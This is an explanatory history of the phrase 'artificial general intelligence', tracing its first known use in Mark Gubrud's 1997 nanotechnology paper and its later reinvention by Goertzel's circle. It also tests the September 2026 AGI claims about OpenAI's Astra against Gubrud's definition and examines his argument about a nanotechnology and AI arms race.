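# Mark Gubrud and the first known use of "artificial general intelligence" (1997)

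## How the phrase was coined, overlooked and found again

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the range of work human intelligence does. The first known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote the paper to warn of an arms race, and he later argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. His phrase went almost unnoticed. Around 2002, a group of AI researchers came up with the same phrase while looking for a book title, and their version spread, first through a small research community and then through the AI industry. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its new model Astra. By then, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term had "steered trillions of dollars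 in investment".

### A paper for a nanotechnology conference

Gubrud prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, in November 1997. Its organiser, the Foresight Institute, was a nonprofit that the engineer K. Eric Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and prepare society for it. Gubrud was an outsider to AI research, and in the abstract he gave Maryland's physics department as his address.

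The conference's central idea came from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed a machine, the molecular assembler, that would build products by placing molecules precisely. The idea is powerful mainly because an assembler could also build copies of itself, so the number of assemblers would keep doubling for as long as raw material and energy lasted. Gubrud supposed that a copy might take as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, one machine would become about a trillion after ten hours, or forty doublings. The assemblers would then build larger production equipment, which would make finished goods. Drexler and his followers call this molecular manufacturing. Nobody has achieved it. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that no one was even close, and *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) described the technology as nonexistent and possibly unfeasible.

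People in these circles often discussed artificial intelligence alongside nanotechnology. In the foreword to Drexler's book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky discussed the likely effects of the two together. According to a later Foresight Institute article, which would come first was a perennial question, discussed at the institute's meetings since the first conference. Gubrud's audience would have found nothing odd in a paper that covered both, and probably had no reason to pay special attention to his wording.

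Foresight's website labels the paper's abstract as a poster abstract but its full text as a draft for a talk. It is therefore unclear whether Gubrud presented a poster or gave a talk, but the word "draft" shows that the text on the website was not a finished publication.

Gubrud uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times in the paper's running text, once in the abstract, once in the overview, and twice in a late section on AI, where he also defines it. He puts "advanced" in front of it twice and never shortens it to AGI. Elsewhere he writes "advanced artificial intelligence", "human-equivalent AI" and, once, "humanoid artificial intelligence", apparently meaning much the same thing. He does not remark that the phrase is new, and it appears in neither the title nor any heading. He seems to have meant it as a clear description rather than a name. This also helps explain why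 the phrase did not catch on, since an AI researcher would have had to read far into a paper about assemblers and warfare to find the definition, and would have found no abbreviation to reuse.

### Expert systems and "strong AI"

In an interview with Steven Levy for WIRED, published in October 2025, Gubrud said he had wanted to distinguish what he meant from expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules to one narrow field. Their builders interview specialists and write what they learn as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", which the program chains together. A system for diagnosing infections may do that job well and still be useless for anything else, because it has no rules for other tasks.

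This was what AI ordinarily looked like to a reader in the 1990s. The summer 1989 issue of AI Magazine carried the second part of an article by Randall Davis on how far expert systems could go, along with a survey of the literature on them. In the same issue, Hugo de Garis asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and used his own word, "artilect", for the result. Gubrud was therefore not alone in finding the existing vocabulary too limited. The ambition to build real thinking machines had become slightly disreputable. Ben Goertzel, who would do the most to spread the term AGI, told Musser that people considered anyone who talked about building them "a nutcase".

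The term "artificial intelligence" had once covered the larger ambition. According to *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025), on the etymology site Wordorigins.org, John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in 1955 to propose a summer project at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Three years later a Michigan newspaper reported a prediction that by 2000 "artificial intelligence machines" would keep books, translate languages, run factories and fly aeroplanes, which is close to the range of work Gubrud had in mind. By his time people were using the term for much more limited programs, and adding "general" restored its earlier, broader meaning.

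Another available term, "strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy. John Searle had introduced it in 1980 for a claim he meant to refute, that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Because the claim concerns what a machine is, a person could reject it and still expect machines to do every human job. The inventor Ray Kurzweil nonetheless used "strong AI" for machines of broad human-level ability, and "narrow AI" for the opposite. The philosophical sense would have suited Gubrud especially poorly, since he stated explicitly that the systems he was describing did not need to be conscious.

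### The second coinage

Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the phrase came up again around 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he came to prefer it to the other suggestions.

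The editors also considered "strong AI", but Goertzel had two complaints about it. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems. The computer Deep Blue, for example, played chess well enough to beat the world champion in 1997. Searle had also already given "strong AI" a different meaning.

He told a fuller version of the story in a later interview on Lex Fridman's podcast, transcribed as AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI*. Another reason he gave there for dropping "Real AI" was that his other work, applying machine learning to genetic data and to the sentiment of chat messages, was real AI too. The correspondents considered "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI". Pei Wang, another former employee of Goertzel's, wanted "general artificial intelligence", following the Chinese word order. The group rejected it because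 Americans would have read the abbreviation GAI as "gay".

Goertzel's two accounts differ on who suggested the term that was chosen. In 2011 he named Legg without qualification. On the podcast he thought it was either Legg or Peter Voss, who runs an AI company in California, and added that both men may believe they invented the term. The discussion took place on a private email list, so publishing the messages would settle the question. Until then, Legg has the better claim because the earlier account names only him, though even that account came nine years after the event.

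Someone on the list could have known Gubrud's paper. It was on the web, and Goertzel recalls meeting several of his correspondents through transhumanist and singularitarian circles, whose interests overlapped with Foresight's. Somebody might have read the phrase in 1997 and repeated it five years later without remembering where it came from.

But independent reinvention is the likelier explanation. Goertzel reports that Legg and Voss started from psychology, where "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, is the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, and put "artificial" in front of it. Wang gives the same derivation in his introduction to the field on Temple University's website, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Gubrud said he used the phrase to draw a contrast with expert systems. Wang's rival word order also suggests that people were assembling a name from common words,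 so two groups could easily have arrived at the same one. Goertzel himself regards the phrase as "one of these obvious, in hindsight, things".

### How Gubrud's paper came to light

The group learned of Gubrud's earlier use only after they had settled on the name. In the 2011 post, Goertzel writes that a few years after the naming, someone told him about a Maryland researcher who had used the term in a 1997 article. He adds that he and Gubrud, who worked not far from each other, first met at the second AGI conference. On the podcast he gives a shorter account, in which Gubrud came up to him after the book was published and said he had used the term first. Both versions may be true if Goertzel heard about the article before he met Gubrud.

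Neither Goertzel nor Legg disputed the claim. Legg told Levy that they had looked up the paper and found the phrase in it, so he had reinvented the term. Goertzel publicly conceded the point in 2011 and asked readers to tell him about any earlier use. On the podcast he joked that he was waiting for some Russian to turn up with a publication from 1953.

The second AGI conference took place in Arlington, Virginia, on 6–9 March 2009, according to both the *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2009) and AGI-09's *Call For Papers*. Goertzel mistakenly puts it in 2010, and Levy's article mistakenly puts it in 2006. Goertzel also remembers the book *Artificial General Intelligence* as a 2005 publication, while Springer's catalogue lists the hardcover as published at the end of November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007.

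| Event | Dates in later accounts | Dates in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Second AGI conference, where Gubrud and Goertzel met | 2010 (Goertzel); 2006 (WIRED) | 6–9 March 2009 |
| Publication of *Artificial General Intelligence* | 2005 (Goertzel) | Hardcover 30 November 2006; ebook 17 January 2007; copyright 2007 |

The sources of the wrong years are fairly easy to guess. Goertzel may have confused two consecutive conferences, since in the same post he mentions a paper of his from the 2010 conference in Lugano, Switzerland. The 2006 date may come from a workshop held that year in Bethesda, Maryland, which led to the annual conferences that began in 2008. Gubrud could in principle have introduced himself there, but the workshop was not the second conference. It also fits badly with Goertzel's memory that the book was already out, since the book went on sale only in December 2006. If Gubrud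 introduced himself at the second conference, as he did according to both accounts, the year was 2009.

The correction barely affects who deserves credit. Whichever date is right, Gubrud spoke to Goertzel several years after the email discussion, so their conversation cannot have been the source of the book's title.

### Who gets credit for what

Several people share credit for the phrase "artificial general intelligence." Gubrud made the first known use of it, and Legg, or possibly Voss, reinvented it. Goertzel popularized it by putting it on the cover of a book with Pennachin and helping to steer the conference series that made it the name of a field. The second conference alone drew 67 submissions. The abbreviation "AGI" also came into use through this group.

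Reference works give different dates partly because some date the term's first use and others its popularization. Dictionary.com's entry for *artificial general intelligence* dates the first recorded use to 2005–10, which fits the book but misses Gubrud. Wiktionary's entry dates Gubrud's use to as early as 1997 and Goertzel's popularization of the term to around 2002. But 2002 is early for popularization, since the naming took place in private email and the book was still four years away. In IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) credit Goertzel with popularizing the term in 2007 at Legg's suggestion. The 2007 date matches the book's copyright page.

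Springer goes further in its description of the book, claiming that the body of research it collects had never had a name and that the editors "christen it" AGI. Gubrud's paper does not quite contradict this, because he had used the words for a kind of machine that might one day exist, while Goertzel and Pennachin used them for a research programme already under way. Their use of the phrase as the name of a field may well have been new in 2006.

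The history of "artificial intelligence" is a reason for caution about calling Gubrud's use of his phrase the first. For years the earliest example of "artificial intelligence" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* was the Dartmouth proposal of 1955. In *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the contributor who had supplied that example describes how he tried hard to find an older one and came to think the search hopeless, then tried once more and found a use from 1951. Another member of the list had already found it and sent it to a dictionary of science fiction. It was in Edmond Hamilton's space adventure *Moon of the Forgotten*, in which a giant robot has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". The story had appeared in a pulp magazine, outside the technical literature.

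Someone is at least as likely to find an earlier use of "artificial general intelligence." The words are ordinary, and a psychologist, philosopher or novelist could have put them together at any time after the 1950s without thinking it worth a comment. Gubrud's paper was also easier to find because Foresight put it on the web in the 1990s and kept it there, while a conference handout or technical report from 1985 may exist only on paper.

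A prominent earlier use is unlikely, however. Goertzel asked publicly for earlier uses in 2011, when the term was already catching on, and it has since become one of the most discussed in technology, so anyone with an older example would have good reason to produce it. By the time of the podcast Goertzel was still only joking about one, and neither dictionary has anything before 1997. This evidence is much weaker against obscure uses, since Gubrud's own was obscure for years. "First known use" is therefore the right description, and "coined" is safe only in the sense that he seems to have come up with the phrase independently.

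Anyone looking for earlier uses would also have to search for Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence". In Wang's phrase "general" describes a kind of AI, whereas in the now-standard "artificial general intelligence", at least as Legg and Voss reasoned, "general intelligence" is the psychologists' term and "artificial" describes how it is obtained. An example of Wang's order from before 1997 would show that someone else had seen a need for the word "general", but Gubrud's would still be the earliest known use of the standard phrase.

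## What Gubrud meant by artificial general intelligence

Gubrud defines the phrase in one sentence late in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The systems must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He adds that engineers may model the systems on the brain but don't have to, and that the systems need not be conscious or have any other competence that their application does not strictly require.

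Gubrud compares machine and brain only in complexity and speed, so his definition is not the same as "AI as intelligent as a human". He gives no measure of complexity, but he was probably thinking of something like a count of parts, because he goes on to compare electronic components with neurons by their number, density and signal speed. The machine's generality lies in the knowledge it reasons with and the range of work it can take over. He sets no minimum score and requires only that the machine be good enough to use in a person's place.

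Gubrud defines "advanced artificial general intelligence", which could imply a less advanced kind that meets only some of the conditions. He probably did not intend this distinction, since he leaves out "advanced" in the sentence just before.

### Three hard cases

Gubrud's requirement of brain-like complexity looks more like a guess about what general intelligence would take than a separate test of it. A machine that could do all human work but was much simpler than a brain would not meet his definition as written, but he would almost certainly have counted it anyway. Straight after the definition, he explains that what matters is that such systems can replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. A country could automate its arms factories just as thoroughly with the simpler machine.

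A system that excels at text but cannot run a mine or fly an airplane fails Gubrud's definition. Such systems now exist. In March 2025, as Erika Johnson recounts on the University of California's website, researchers at UC San Diego found that people in a Turing test judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Four scholars at the university concluded that current language models already are AGI. Gubrud required more than conversation, but not a body, since he wrote of replacing brains. A model without hands would qualify for the job of flying an aircraft if it could do so once someone connected it to the electronic controls.

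A set of specialized systems that together cover every job is harder to judge against Gubrud's definition. He wrote "systems" in the plural, and a country with such a set might automate as much as a country with one general machine. But he also required reasoning with general knowledge, which the expert systems of his day could not do. This requirement matters in practice because specialized systems cover the jobs their builders foresaw, and a new weapon creates new jobs, from retooling factories to working out countermeasures. People would have to do this new work unless the set could handle it without its builders' help. To do that, something in the set would have to acquire and apply general knowledge, so the set would meet the definition.

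Gubrud's phrase "essentially any" allows for a few gaps in what a system can do. A commenter in *AGI is Here*, an online debate, used a stricter standard, under which a system is narrow if there is even one computer task that a typical human can do and the system cannot.

### Why equal intelligence would mean greater capability

Gubrud thought that a machine which merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it could get more done without thinking any better. A machine that reasoned only as well as an engineer would not get distracted, take breaks or tire. It would have immediate access to fast calculation, databases and even robotic workshops where it could build and test prototypes. Educating another engineer takes about twenty years, but a copy of the machine and its software would need no education, so only manufacturing capacity would limit the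 number of copies. Their owners could then network them and set them to work on one large problem.

Gubrud adds that electronic components already pass signals a million times faster than neurons do. If thinking sped up in proportion, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. Gubrud does not make this claim, and he says these images only suggest what may be possible. Signal speed is the weakest of his reasons, because a computer may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion. Copying is the strongest, because it works even if each machine thinks at a human pace.

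The point about fatigue holds only if the machine can work unsupervised, because a tireless machine is much less useful if somebody has to stay awake to watch it. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) describes how the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to watch over it for three hours.

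Gubrud thought it realistic to expect that AI would be only roughly human-like and would evolve through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". A machine might be far better than people at some tasks while still worse at others, and by the time it matched them at its weakest task, it would be well ahead at the rest.

This was a good prediction. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that OpenAI at first imagined a point that everyone would agree was AGI, but that things have not gone that way at all. The paper *A Definition of AGI* scores AI systems in ten areas of human cognition and describes the results as "jagged", because the systems are proficient in knowledge-intensive areas but have critical deficits in more basic ones.

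For timing, Gubrud cited a 1988 work by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He took from it the forecast that computers would equal and then surpass human brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades, if computer power kept growing as it had. Cost matters because a computer as powerful as a brain would replace few workers if it cost a billion dollars. The forecast is about hardware, so it supports the condition about complexity and speed but doesn't address how anyone would write software that reasons with general knowledge.

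Moravec's paradox is a reason for caution. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the paradox, first described in the same year, is that tasks that are easy for humans are hard for machines, and often vice versa. Computers perform complex mathematics, while most robots struggle to fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Gubrud does not discuss the paradox, though it bears directly on his examples of mines and factories.

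### Later definitions

Levy wrote in WIRED that dropping the last clause of Gubrud's definition, which covers industrial and military operations, leaves the definition most people use today. This is about half right. Most later definitions leave out the military, and many leave out physical work too. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and then doing what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. *A Definition of AGI* is in this tradition, since its standard is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

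But Levy's shortened version would keep the comparison with the brain's complexity and speed, which has largely dropped out of use, and remove the part that most resembles OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gubrud and OpenAI both define the machine by the work it can take over. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson did the same with his "employment test", described in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

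A machine can still meet Gubrud's definition or OpenAI's without meeting both. One that beat people at 60% of economically valuable work and was useless for the rest would be AGI under OpenAI's charter, but not under Gubrud's definition, which requires a machine to be usable in "essentially any" phase of operations. A machine exactly as good as an average worker at every job would meet Gubrud's definition but not the charter's, because it would not outperform people.

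Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's definition contains a value judgement, since wages, regulation and institutions affect what counts as economically valuable. Gubrud avoided this problem by naming the kinds of operation he meant, but his definition therefore leaves out work such as nursing or teaching, which mattered less to an argument about arms production.

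Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition, which jasmi.news quotes, is further from Gubrud's. They wanted systems to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and to be able to solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones that the systems had not known about when they were created. Their learning condition resembles Gubrud's requirement that a system acquire general knowledge, but he would have required self-understanding only if a job depended on it. Legg, who probably suggested the phrase to Goertzel and Pennachin, later took a position closer to Gubrud's. In 2008 he and Marcus Hutter characterized intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and found requirements about particular mental processes too narrow.

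### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He had been less definite in the Stratechery interview before the announcement, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

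Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he also promised 400,000 more processors. Huang has a commercial interest in the matter. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg notes that he did not mention this test in the September post.

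The AGI Society, a research association linked to the AGI conferences, reviewed both statements a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so the society compared Astra with many proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game and Nilsson's employment test. Gubrud's three conditions offer another way to assess the claims.

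Astra does well on speed. Brockman says it often gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages faster than any human could. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size or architecture, so outsiders cannot compare its complexity with a brain's, but the first of the hard cases suggests that this comparison matters little.

Astra meets Gubrud's condition about general knowledge, or comes very close. ARC-AGI-3 tests an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. The gap in scores suggests that much depends on letting the model keep what it has already worked out. Gubrud did not care how a system stored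 its knowledge, so preserving Astra's reasoning should not count against it. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Astra does not meet Gubrud's definition because the range of work it can do is too narrow. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so it still fails a substantial share of tasks even at a desk. Its best case for military usefulness is hacking. OpenAI classed it as the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios, this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. But hacking is only one phase of military operations, and Gubrud's definition covers essentially all of them.

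The AGI Society lists evaluations of Astra in fields such as computer use, software engineering and science, but none in robotics, so the evidence on physical work comes from other systems. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview from about 2025, OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew recalls that the company spent years teaching a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. He says a company like Physical Intelligence can now solve a wide variety of problems in months, such as folding laundry and packing egg crates. This is rapid progress, but such robots are still far from being able to run a mine.

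Combining Astra's desk work with other systems' warehouse work would not show that AGI has arrived, because even together these systems have not been shown to cover nearly all industrial and military work. The AGI Society also gives a reason not to credit Astra with what other systems can do. For example, OpenAI reported that a more capable internal model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra did not come up with it.

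By Gubrud's definition, Huang and Brockman spoke too soon. They have a somewhat better case under the definition in OpenAI's charter, because a model might outperform people at most economically valuable work without being able to do much physical work. Whether it could depends on how much of that work is done at a computer. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) interpreted the announcement using the charter's definition.

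Some of the objections to their claims would not hold under Gubrud's definition either, because lacking a skill would count only if a factory or an army needed it. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age there were surely trivial things an eight-year-old could do that Astra could not. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage listed ten things AGI should be able to do, including laughing at the right moments in a film.

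## The arms race the paper warned of

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud argued that rival countries with assemblers or AGI could not keep an armed peace. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate because no government could expect to win a nuclear war. He thought the new technologies would break that stalemate, and that the greatest danger would come while they were still emerging.

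Gubrud argued that self-replicating production would destroy two kinds of stability described in Cold War strategy. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains much by building weapons faster than the other, for instance because a rival would match any extra effort and falling slightly behind does little harm. Crisis stability means that neither side gains much by striking first or making other early moves, such as mobilizing or seizing territory. A confrontation can have one without the other. For example, two countries that hide their missiles in submarines may keep building more of them for decades, yet neither has a reason to fire first.

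### What an hour's delay would cost

Since assemblers double in number with each generation, a country that starts one generation late has half its rival's production capacity. With Gubrud's fifteen-minute generations, an hour's delay gives the rival four extra doublings, or 16 times the capacity. He thought that even a few-to-one imbalance might be enough to ensure that a surprise attack succeeded.

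The lead disappears once both sides run out of material or energy. Suppose two countries each start with one assembler and have the resources for a trillion, but one starts an hour later. The first reaches its limit after about ten hours, when the second has about 69 billion, and the second catches up an hour after that. Such a brief lead makes the situation more dangerous, because a government that wants to exploit it has to do so almost at once. Gubrud saw the same pressure on a weaker country that began its buildup in secret. Once its enemies found out, it might feel compelled to attack before it lost its advantage.

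Delays matter far less in ordinary industry. If a factory system doubles its capacity every year, a month's delay leaves the rival only about 6% ahead.

| Time to double | Rival starts an hour earlier | Rival starts a month earlier | Head start needed for 16-to-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16-to-1 lead | Rival reaches its resource limit before the other side begins | 1 hour |
| 1 month | 0.1% lead | 2-to-1 lead | 4 months |
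| 1 year | 0.008% lead | 6% lead | 4 years |

### Could the first power win outright?

Gubrud expected several countries to develop assemblers at about the same time. The underlying research was already international, and he thought industry would pay for most of it unless a threat appeared like the one that prompted the atomic bomb project. A crash programme would be very expensive and could gain a lead of a few years at most.

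At Gubrud's figure of fifteen minutes per generation, assemblers could go through 2,880 generations in a month. Even if two countries got assemblers only a month apart, the first could fill its territory with weapons before the second had made any.

A few months earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had started a discussion about controlling weapons of mass destruction on the Extropians list, an email list about radical future technologies, with the post *Hanson antiproliferation method?* (1997). He soon said he found it "very dubious" that the first nanotechnology power would not gain world dominion. Mark Grant (1997) replied with imaginary posts from 1937 and 1337 that made the same prediction about nuclear weapons and gunpowder. He argued that when several groups can develop a technology, a balance of power soon follows.

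Bostrom answered that the stronger nanotechnology power could eliminate a weaker one and then easily repair its own war damage. He added that he was predicting this, not recommending it. Another member, Carl Feynman, doubted that a leader could gather the resources it needed without alerting everyone else, who would work frantically to catch up. Bostrom replied that the leader would work just as hard to stay ahead, and that at some point a small technical step would bring a huge military advantage. Responding to the suggestion that the laggards could pool their efforts, he said they would find it more attractive to work with the leader.

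Grant's precedents are weak because neither gunpowder nor nuclear weapons can make more of themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) pointed out this difference in the same discussion. He thought stability would depend on the number of powers. He wrote that "We'd be doomed" with more than a hundred, but that with three or four the situation might resemble the nuclear balance, adjusted for the chance of a successful first strike.

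Whether Gubrud or Bostrom was right about the lead depends largely on how quickly the first assemblers could double. Gubrud expected early ones to be slower and to need special facilities such as vats of fluid. If they took weeks to double, rivals a few months behind might catch up before anyone built assemblers that doubled in fifteen minutes. If they were fast from the start, Bostrom's view is more plausible. Gubrud's arms race does not require a decisive lead, however. He thought the most compelling reason to expect a race was that countries would fear a rival's lead and try to prevent it.

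### Mixed forces at sea and in orbit

Gubrud argued that opposing forces would be unstable wherever they mixed, even if they were evenly matched. During the Cold War, submarines made a first strike less tempting because an attacker could not find them all. He expected assemblers to fill the oceans with tiny sensors, so that nothing as large as a Trident submarine could hide. Small weapons from both sides would follow and would be in contact with each other throughout the sea.

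An attacker could send a coded order for all its weapons to fire at the same instant. The victim might program its own weapons to retaliate automatically, but the warning could travel no faster than light. If opposing devices are a metre apart and a weapon crosses the gap at a kilometre per second, it hits after a millisecond, when a warning has travelled at most 300 kilometres. Devices further away are hit before the warning reaches them. As the buildup continues, the gaps shrink and the advantage of striking first grows.

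The same reasoning applies even more strongly in orbit, where some weapons could strike at or near the speed of light. Distances do not shrink this way along land borders, but Gubrud expected that faster missiles would give a country only minutes before an enormous attack.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

An enemy's nuclear weapons might deter a government from striking first even if it saw an advantage in doing so. Gubrud thought this deterrent would remain powerful until nanotechnology was very refined, and Bostrom also conceded that it would work in the early stages. But Gubrud expected it to weaken. Assembler-built machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps in days. Swarms of cheap interceptors could destroy some of the missiles in a limited attack. Insect-sized devices could slip into a country and disable its weapons, and if the country found them, it might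 not know whether they were part of ordinary spying or the start of a war.

He admitted that these scenarios assume one side is far ahead while the other stands still. A country that feared for its deterrent could build more warheads. He estimated that the world had made about 125,000 since 1945, and he could easily imagine stockpiles in the millions with assemblers. Deterrence might then survive at a far higher level of potential destruction, though he was unsure this would be stable. Umbrello and Baum are more hopeful. They count nuclear disarmament among the likely benefits of molecular manufacturing, though they also expect more violence by rogue actors.

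The political scientist James Fearon makes a strong case that deterrence would survive AGI. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organization RAND. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at nearly the same moment, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that it could not realistically rehearse. The defender could add decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon also relays a suggestion that, if submarines became easy to detect at sea, countries could put their missile submarines in lakes such as Superior or Baikal. This would help against Gubrud's sensors too, since a country has a much better chance of keeping them out of its own lakes than out of the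 open sea.

Fearon does not discuss shelters for entire populations or an attacker that could rebuild its cities quickly. Gubrud's case against deterrence is therefore strongest if assemblers work. If AGI arrives without them, Fearon has the better argument, because a shelter system would still take years to dig, however good the plan.

### What countries would fight over

Gubrud thought that separate armed forces within reach of each other could drift into war even without ill will, but he also expected serious quarrels. If countries could make nearly everything at home from local materials, world trade would shrink, and so would their common interest in peace. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, later made the same argument. In Gubrud's view, wage labour would also disappear. He feared that insecure and idle populations would turn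 to demagogues, just as assemblers made it possible to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space. He considered these unowned resources the issue most likely to divide even friendly democracies.

Feynman had raised a good objection to this kind of reasoning on the Extropians list. He argued that nanotechnology makes conquest cheaper but also less profitable, because everything else gets cheaper too, and a country that wants raw materials can go to the asteroid belt. Bostrom replied that half the universe was at stake, along with the chance to remove a future enemy. Feynman's objection weakens the case for wars over farmland or factories, but it applies less to the disputes Gubrud had in mind, since nobody owns the asteroid belt and several countries might claim it.

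### AI without assemblers

Assemblers may be impossible, and Umbrello and Baum cite the chemist Richard Smalley among the doubters. They also note that ribosomes in living cells already build proteins from instructions in RNA, and that scanning tunnelling microscopes can move individual atoms into place. These examples are reasons not to dismiss assemblers, but both are far from a machine that could equip an army.

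Gubrud wrote that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas". In his view, people had limited the scale of industry and war more than materials or technology had. Engineers got tired and went home, even when they believed the enemy was evil, and soldiers and citizens resisted senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove these limits. Production could run without workers, and a government could order its forces into action "without delay or resistance". A fully automated production system could also, in principle, reproduce itself.

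The arithmetic supports only part of this. Gubrud acknowledged that conventional factories would probably copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers. If they doubled every year, a rival would have to delay a full year to fall behind two to one, which would give it time to notice the new factories, debate them and respond. Such factories also couldn't dig a nation's shelters in days or quickly fill the sea with microscopic weapons.

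The race to design better weapons is a more serious problem. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2011 outline of a paper on AI arms races that a country only months behind could fall many technological generations behind if its rival's AI greatly accelerated research. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. They thought a gap of many generations might let the leader safely disarm nuclear rivals. But factories still have to build most new weapons, which gives the other side time. Cyberweapons are the main exception because they need no production line.

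AI would also remove human reluctance to fight, even if factories grew slowly. So AI alone could produce a dangerous arms race, and perhaps a sudden one in software. But it could not produce the race against the clock that Gubrud described for assemblers, so "essentially the same" is too strong.

### The worst case and the singularity

Gubrud thought the worst case was for assemblers to arrive at the same time as advanced AI or after it. AI could speed up the design of extremely complicated nanosystems, and assemblers could build far more powerful computers. If assemblers came early, people would have some time to understand self-replicating industry, but if they came late, the step from breakthrough to mass deployment would probably be too fast to control. AI has since advanced enormously and nobody has built an assembler, so if assemblers ever arrive, they will probably come after advanced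 AI, as he feared.

He connected this case with the "technological singularity", an idea he took from a 1993 work by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Once AI systems can do engineering as well as people, they may improve themselves, and progress may accelerate until nobody can foresee what follows. Gubrud did not say this was certain, but he thought that if it was coming, people could at best influence the conditions under which it began. He was especially afraid of a superhuman technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself".

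Gubrud compared approaching a singularity to falling into a black hole. Gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of a falling object than on the farther end, so the object stretches and may break up before it arrives. Likewise, accelerating progress would widen the gaps between countries and upset the balance between them, even if they never reached a singularity. Similarly, by the delay formula, if one country stays a month behind another while the doubling time falls from a year to a month, the other's lead grows from 6% to two-to-one.

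### Gubrud's remedies

Gubrud knew that a ban on every use of nanostructures in weapons would be easy to dismiss as unverifiable. But he thought countries could verify a commitment not to mass-produce arms, or prepare the facilities for doing so, by agreeing to host their treaty partners' monitoring equipment. He wanted this commitment in place before any large confrontation began, though he recognized that arms control has little support except when people fear war, which is usually when agreement is hardest.

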